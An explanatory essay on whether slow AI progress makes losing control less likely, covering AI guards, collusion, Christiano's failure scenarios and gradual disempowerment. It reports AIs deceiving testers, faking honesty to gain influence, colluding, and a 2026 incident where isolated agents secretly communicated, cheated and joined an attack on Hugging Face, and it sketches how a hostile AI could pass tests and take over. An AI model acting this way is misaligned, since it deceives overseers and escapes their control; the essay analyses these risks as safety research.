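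Failures also show up early. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. When an AI cheats clumsily, its developers have a chance to find out why before a more capable AI cheats in ways that are harder to catch.

A 2026 version of the argument adds that a new system should start with far less computing power than the systems supervising it. Suppose it gets 20% more out of each chip than they do but has only a tenth as many chips. Its total capacity is then 1.2 × 0.1, or 12% of theirs. If it turns out to be hostile, it loses, and the developers can correct their mistake and try again.

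Adding up ability this way is reasonable only when the difference in quality is small. A thousand chess beginners voting on each move would still lose to a grandmaster. The rule therefore depends on small steps, which become harder to arrange as progress speeds up. If ten years of progress happened in one, developers would have to finish a round of testing every three days instead of every month to keep the steps the same size.

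Smaller steps also require more of them, which gives alignment more chances to fail. Suppose people can align an AI 1.1 times as capable as themselves, which can then do the same for its successor, and so on. Reaching ten times human ability takes about 24 steps. If each step has a 1% chance of a failure that nobody catches, the whole chain works 79% of the time. If the chance is 5%, it works only 29% of the time.

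Developers would also have to follow the rule, which means running their best system on a fraction of their chips while competitors may use all of theirs. And they would have to stop when they found a problem. Kokotajlo says that in several war games at the AI Futures Project, mildly superhuman AIs told their chief executives that they could not reliably align the next generation, and the chief executives overruled them because rivals would race ahead. Real companies may be more careful, as optimists expect, once they have strong evidence that a powerful system is hostile, but the plan needs them to act on weak evidence too. The essay that proposes the rule suggests that the plan might keep the risk of catastrophe below 25%, but clearly not below 1%.

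### Who directs the weaker AIs?

Weaker AIs protect people only while people can direct them better than a stronger new system can. Like chips or money, they are a resource that strengthens whoever uses it best. If the new system can out-plan humanity, it might deceive the older AIs, use them for its own purposes, or shut them down and use their chips.

Each AI can be only slightly more capable than the one before it while the gap between AI and unaided humans keeps growing. After 20 small steps, the AIs guarding the newest one may still be a good match for it, but people may no longer be able to tell whether the guards' reports are honest. People's safety would then depend on the guards' loyalty.

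Optimists answer that a new AI that is only slightly smarter and has few chips could hardly overpower many existing AIs that already suspect it. This is convincing for a single step if the existing AIs are loyal. Optimists add that each loyal generation has the same reason as people to make sure the next one is loyal, and will not hand over power until it is satisfied. But by the same reasoning, a generation loyal only to its own goals would try to build a successor that shares them, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, so a single undetected failure could make every later generation disloyal.

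### Steady progress, sudden danger

An AI's skill can grow at a constant rate while its chance of winning changes quickly. Chess players measure skill in Elo points, and the expected score of a player who is *d* points ahead is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Chess programs have gained about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. Under the Elo formula, a program improving at that rate needs about 15 years to go from scoring 10% against a given opponent to scoring 90%. The actual change was faster. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and by 2010 a grandmaster could expect to lose 90%. In most of the other 30 years, another 50 points hardly affected who won.

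Automated coding changed even faster. OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, and GitHub launched its coding assistant Copilot in 2021. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was only somewhat useful to programmers, because agents tended to build on their own mistakes. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could do much of the work of software development, although it was an ordinary improvement on earlier models.

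A small gain in reliability at each step can turn a tool that needs constant supervision into one that can work alone. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without error in 37% of attempts. At 99.9%, it does so in 90% of attempts.

A takeover might have a similar threshold, since it would probably require several abilities at once, such as escaping from a company's computers, persuading people, designing weapons and improving AI. If each of four abilities works half the time, all four work together 6% of the time, but if each works 90% of the time, that rises to 66%.

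These abilities may not arrive together, which would let people study some of them before the set is complete. If the last ability arrives late, the final step is more dangerous, because the others will have kept improving in the meantime. But defenders who know which ability is missing can at least watch for it.

The "sudden" change took about nine months in coding and ten years in chess. If progress were half as fast, the change would take twice as long, but it would not necessarily be visible. Programmers could see coding agents improve because they used them every day. People can't similarly observe how often an AI would succeed in taking over, so they may not know when AI becomes able to do it.

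### Only one real try

Yudkowsky argues that humanity gets only one real try at aligning superintelligence. People can safely experiment on AI only while it is too weak to defeat them, because a failed experiment on a stronger system would be their last. Whatever they learn from weak systems therefore has to carry over to strong ones the first time.

Gradual progress doesn't remove this difficulty. Yudkowsky compares it to a city raising a dragon. Whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, the city has to predict how a dragon that can burn it down will behave, using only its experience of dragons that can't. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a sensible thief would repay the ten to get the billion.

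Yudkowsky also draws on space exploration, where engineers can't physically reach a spacecraft to fix a mistake. The Viking 1 lander could receive software updates from Earth so that engineers could correct errors. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so NASA permanently lost contact and couldn't send a fix. The Mars Observer probe went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators think fuel vapours had leaked and built up over 11 months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced.

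Yudkowsky claims that experiments on weaker AI won't teach us enough, though critics often take him to mean that they will teach us nothing. Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he expects trial and error to teach us a great deal beforehand. The two therefore disagree mainly about how much of that learning will carry over to the critical try.

Yudkowsky gives an example in which 24 things change once AI becomes able to kill everyone. People have seen early signs of 12 and imagined another six in advance, which leaves six surprises. If each surprise has a 10% chance of being fatal, humanity has a 53% chance of surviving all six. If each has a 1% chance of being fatal, humanity's chance of survival is 94%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the argument shows that there is a risk but not how large it is.

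A change of conditions doesn't always matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. It matters most if the AI has been behaving well only because it could not yet win. An AI that cheats on its tasks or misunderstands its instructions has no special reason to change its behaviour once it could win, and people might survive its mistakes. The argument therefore depends on how strong the case is for expecting AI systems that are hostile and willing to wait.

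Defenders can also test an AI far more thoroughly than anyone can test a human trustee. They can copy it, put it in thousands of slightly different situations, erase its memory of each one and look for signs of hidden motives in its internal workings. They can also use far more computing power to test the AI than it can use to deceive them.

This is probably the best answer to the comparison with the thief, but more tests help only if they would reveal the problem. If a hostile AI recognises every situation in which it can't win and behaves well in all of them, passing 10,000 tests is no better evidence of safety than passing one. The testers have to make it believe that it could succeed, or find out its motives without relying on its behaviour.

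The AI couldn't rehearse its attack either, and one side still wins a war in which both get only one chance. But people couldn't recover from losing, while another AI could try after the first one failed. If 20 independent attempts each had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%. People would have to respond to the first failed attempt by preventing most of the later ones.

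A slow takeoff would give safety researchers more time and more help. If several years passed between AI about as good as human experts and AI far better than any human, the earlier systems could do much of the safety research. One safety researcher who debated this with Yudkowsky thinks a window of three years would make a takeover about a third as likely. MIRI's staff are more doubtful, because they see no reason to expect AI to speed up safety research more than it speeds up the race to superintelligence.

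### Would AIs check one another or collude?

If many AIs with different goals are about equally capable, each stands to lose if another takes over. They might therefore keep one another in check, much as competing companies can serve the public without caring about it. A slow takeoff makes this more likely because it leaves more projects with similar capabilities.

The number of AIs guarding against a plot matters less than how independently they decide whether to report it. Suppose 20 AIs notice a plot, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 88%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 10%.

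According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), collusion is easier when a fairly small set of actors interact repeatedly and can observe one another's behaviour. An economy in which copies of a few leading models work together all day would fit this description fairly well.

AI agents have already cooperated against the people testing them. According to METR (2026), roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they helped one another cheat and how 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from one internal model, but a second OpenAI model produced roughly 5% of it, so the cooperation was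 not limited to copies of a single system.

The agents were mostly trying to learn how their work would be scored, and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. At least one recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but this early warning did not prevent the attack.

Collusion may not require a shared plan. *PROVE* (2026) describes a simple setting in which two agents check each other's work over ten rounds. The rule is to accept work only after reading its complete log, but the logs are too long to send. An agent that follows the rule must reject everything, and each time it is told that the work was correct and the rejection was a mistake. The feedback therefore rewards the two agents for approving each other's work without reading the logs.

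Recognising harm doesn't guarantee refusal either. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered competing agents secret tools and told them outright that the tools were unfair to the other players, but agents that recognised the harm did not always refuse.

Developers therefore can't assume one AI will report another, especially if both come from the same company, though none of this shows that AIs from different companies, with different goals, would unite against humanity. Using AI guards with different origins and limiting their contact with the systems they watch should help. But even a stable balance between AIs might not protect people. If several superintelligences could all do better by dividing the world, their fear of one another would give them no reason to leave a share for humans.

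### Going out with a whimper or a bang

Some routes to losing control don't require any system to be far ahead of the others. Christiano describes two in *What failure looks like* (2019) and presents them as more realistic than one AI taking its creators by surprise.

In the scenario Paul Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes people much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. Reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and persuading voters is easier than helping them decide well. People give AI the measurable goal and make corrections when the results go wrong. As the economy grows more complicated, they need AI to make the corrections too, and they have to judge those by measurable results. Police forces end up creating a false sense of security, and investors are surrounded by advisers who convince them that their money is making a difference.

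People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they do get richer for a while. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People gradually lose the ability to steer society, although this scenario doesn't require them to die.

"Going out with a bang" starts with AI training, which keeps whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence will perform well, because that is how it gets more. If developers then favour systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Such systems make themselves useful for years, and at first only a few of them fail badly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears.

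People may understand the danger without knowing how large it is. If they deal well with every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one that would justify expensive precautions. Eventually society depends so heavily on AI that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then sets off a few failures, which push other systems into unfamiliar conditions. Influence-seeking AI systems stop cooperating because they now gain more by securing power in the aftermath.

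This could kill a great many people. Whether it killed everyone would depend on what the surviving systems did next and whether they could run without human labour. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which generals give an order and their automated army ignores it.

He thinks fast progress makes both problems worse, but he is worried even if there are several years. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects something closer to the traditional picture, with much the same problems arising inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

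### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, go further, arguing that people could lose control even if no AI ever seeks power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
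3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens.

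The economy shows how this could work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and workers have received around 60% of that output for more than a century. Businesses therefore serve people largely because people have money to spend, and most people have money because their work is useful. Competition pushes companies to replace their workers with AI, just as it pushes them to drop human sign-off, so the change happens even if the companies mean well.

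States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that rely on oil revenue often pay less attention to their citizens, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might do the same. An automated army would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture has also depended on people, since an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. If AIs could keep such an ideology going, it could outlast its followers.

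Governments could respond by taxing the AI economy and sharing out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would only move the problem from the economy to the state, because people would come to depend on the state for their income just as it stopped depending on them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may be richer than ever but decide very little. In the absolute kind, which they think could plausibly end in extinction, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can pay more for land, energy and raw materials. For example, if incomes doubled while food and energy prices rose fourfold, people could afford only half as much food and energy as before. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from lost jobs to people who can't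 afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

Extinction seems much less likely than disempowerment here, because keeping people alive would be cheap. If the economy grew to 1,000 times its present size, a tax of 0.1% would raise as much as the whole world now produces. But some institution would have to collect the tax and spend it on people, and the argument is that institutions may stop doing such things. A single AI in control could decide to spare humanity even if it cared about people only slightly, whereas an economy of competing AIs might contain nobody able to make that decision.

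*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people are losing their influence. This is a weakness in the scenarios, because mass unemployment and political unrest could disrupt the societies that build AI, and the people who still run the mines, power stations and chip factories could stop it. The objection no longer applies once AI doesn't need those people.

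### What more time can and can't do

Slower progress most clearly reduces the dangers that come from surprise. It makes each new system less of a jump from the last, lets people act before a system that behaves suspiciously has improved much, and leaves more time to learn from failures. It also makes it harder for one project to gain an overwhelming advantage over the rest.

A slow takeoff only delays the point at which AI can defeat humanity and alignment has to be right the first time. The delay is valuable if people use it to develop better tests, more independent guards and institutions that can stop a dangerous project. If they instead hand AI control of more power stations, factories and weapons, a hostile system that appears ten years later may need a smaller advantage to win.

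Slower progress would do little to change the incentives behind gradual disempowerment. A company that gains by replacing its staff with AI has the same reason to do it over 20 years as over two. Governments would have longer to adapt, but each change would be smaller and easier to accept. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI do what its owner intends would not be enough.
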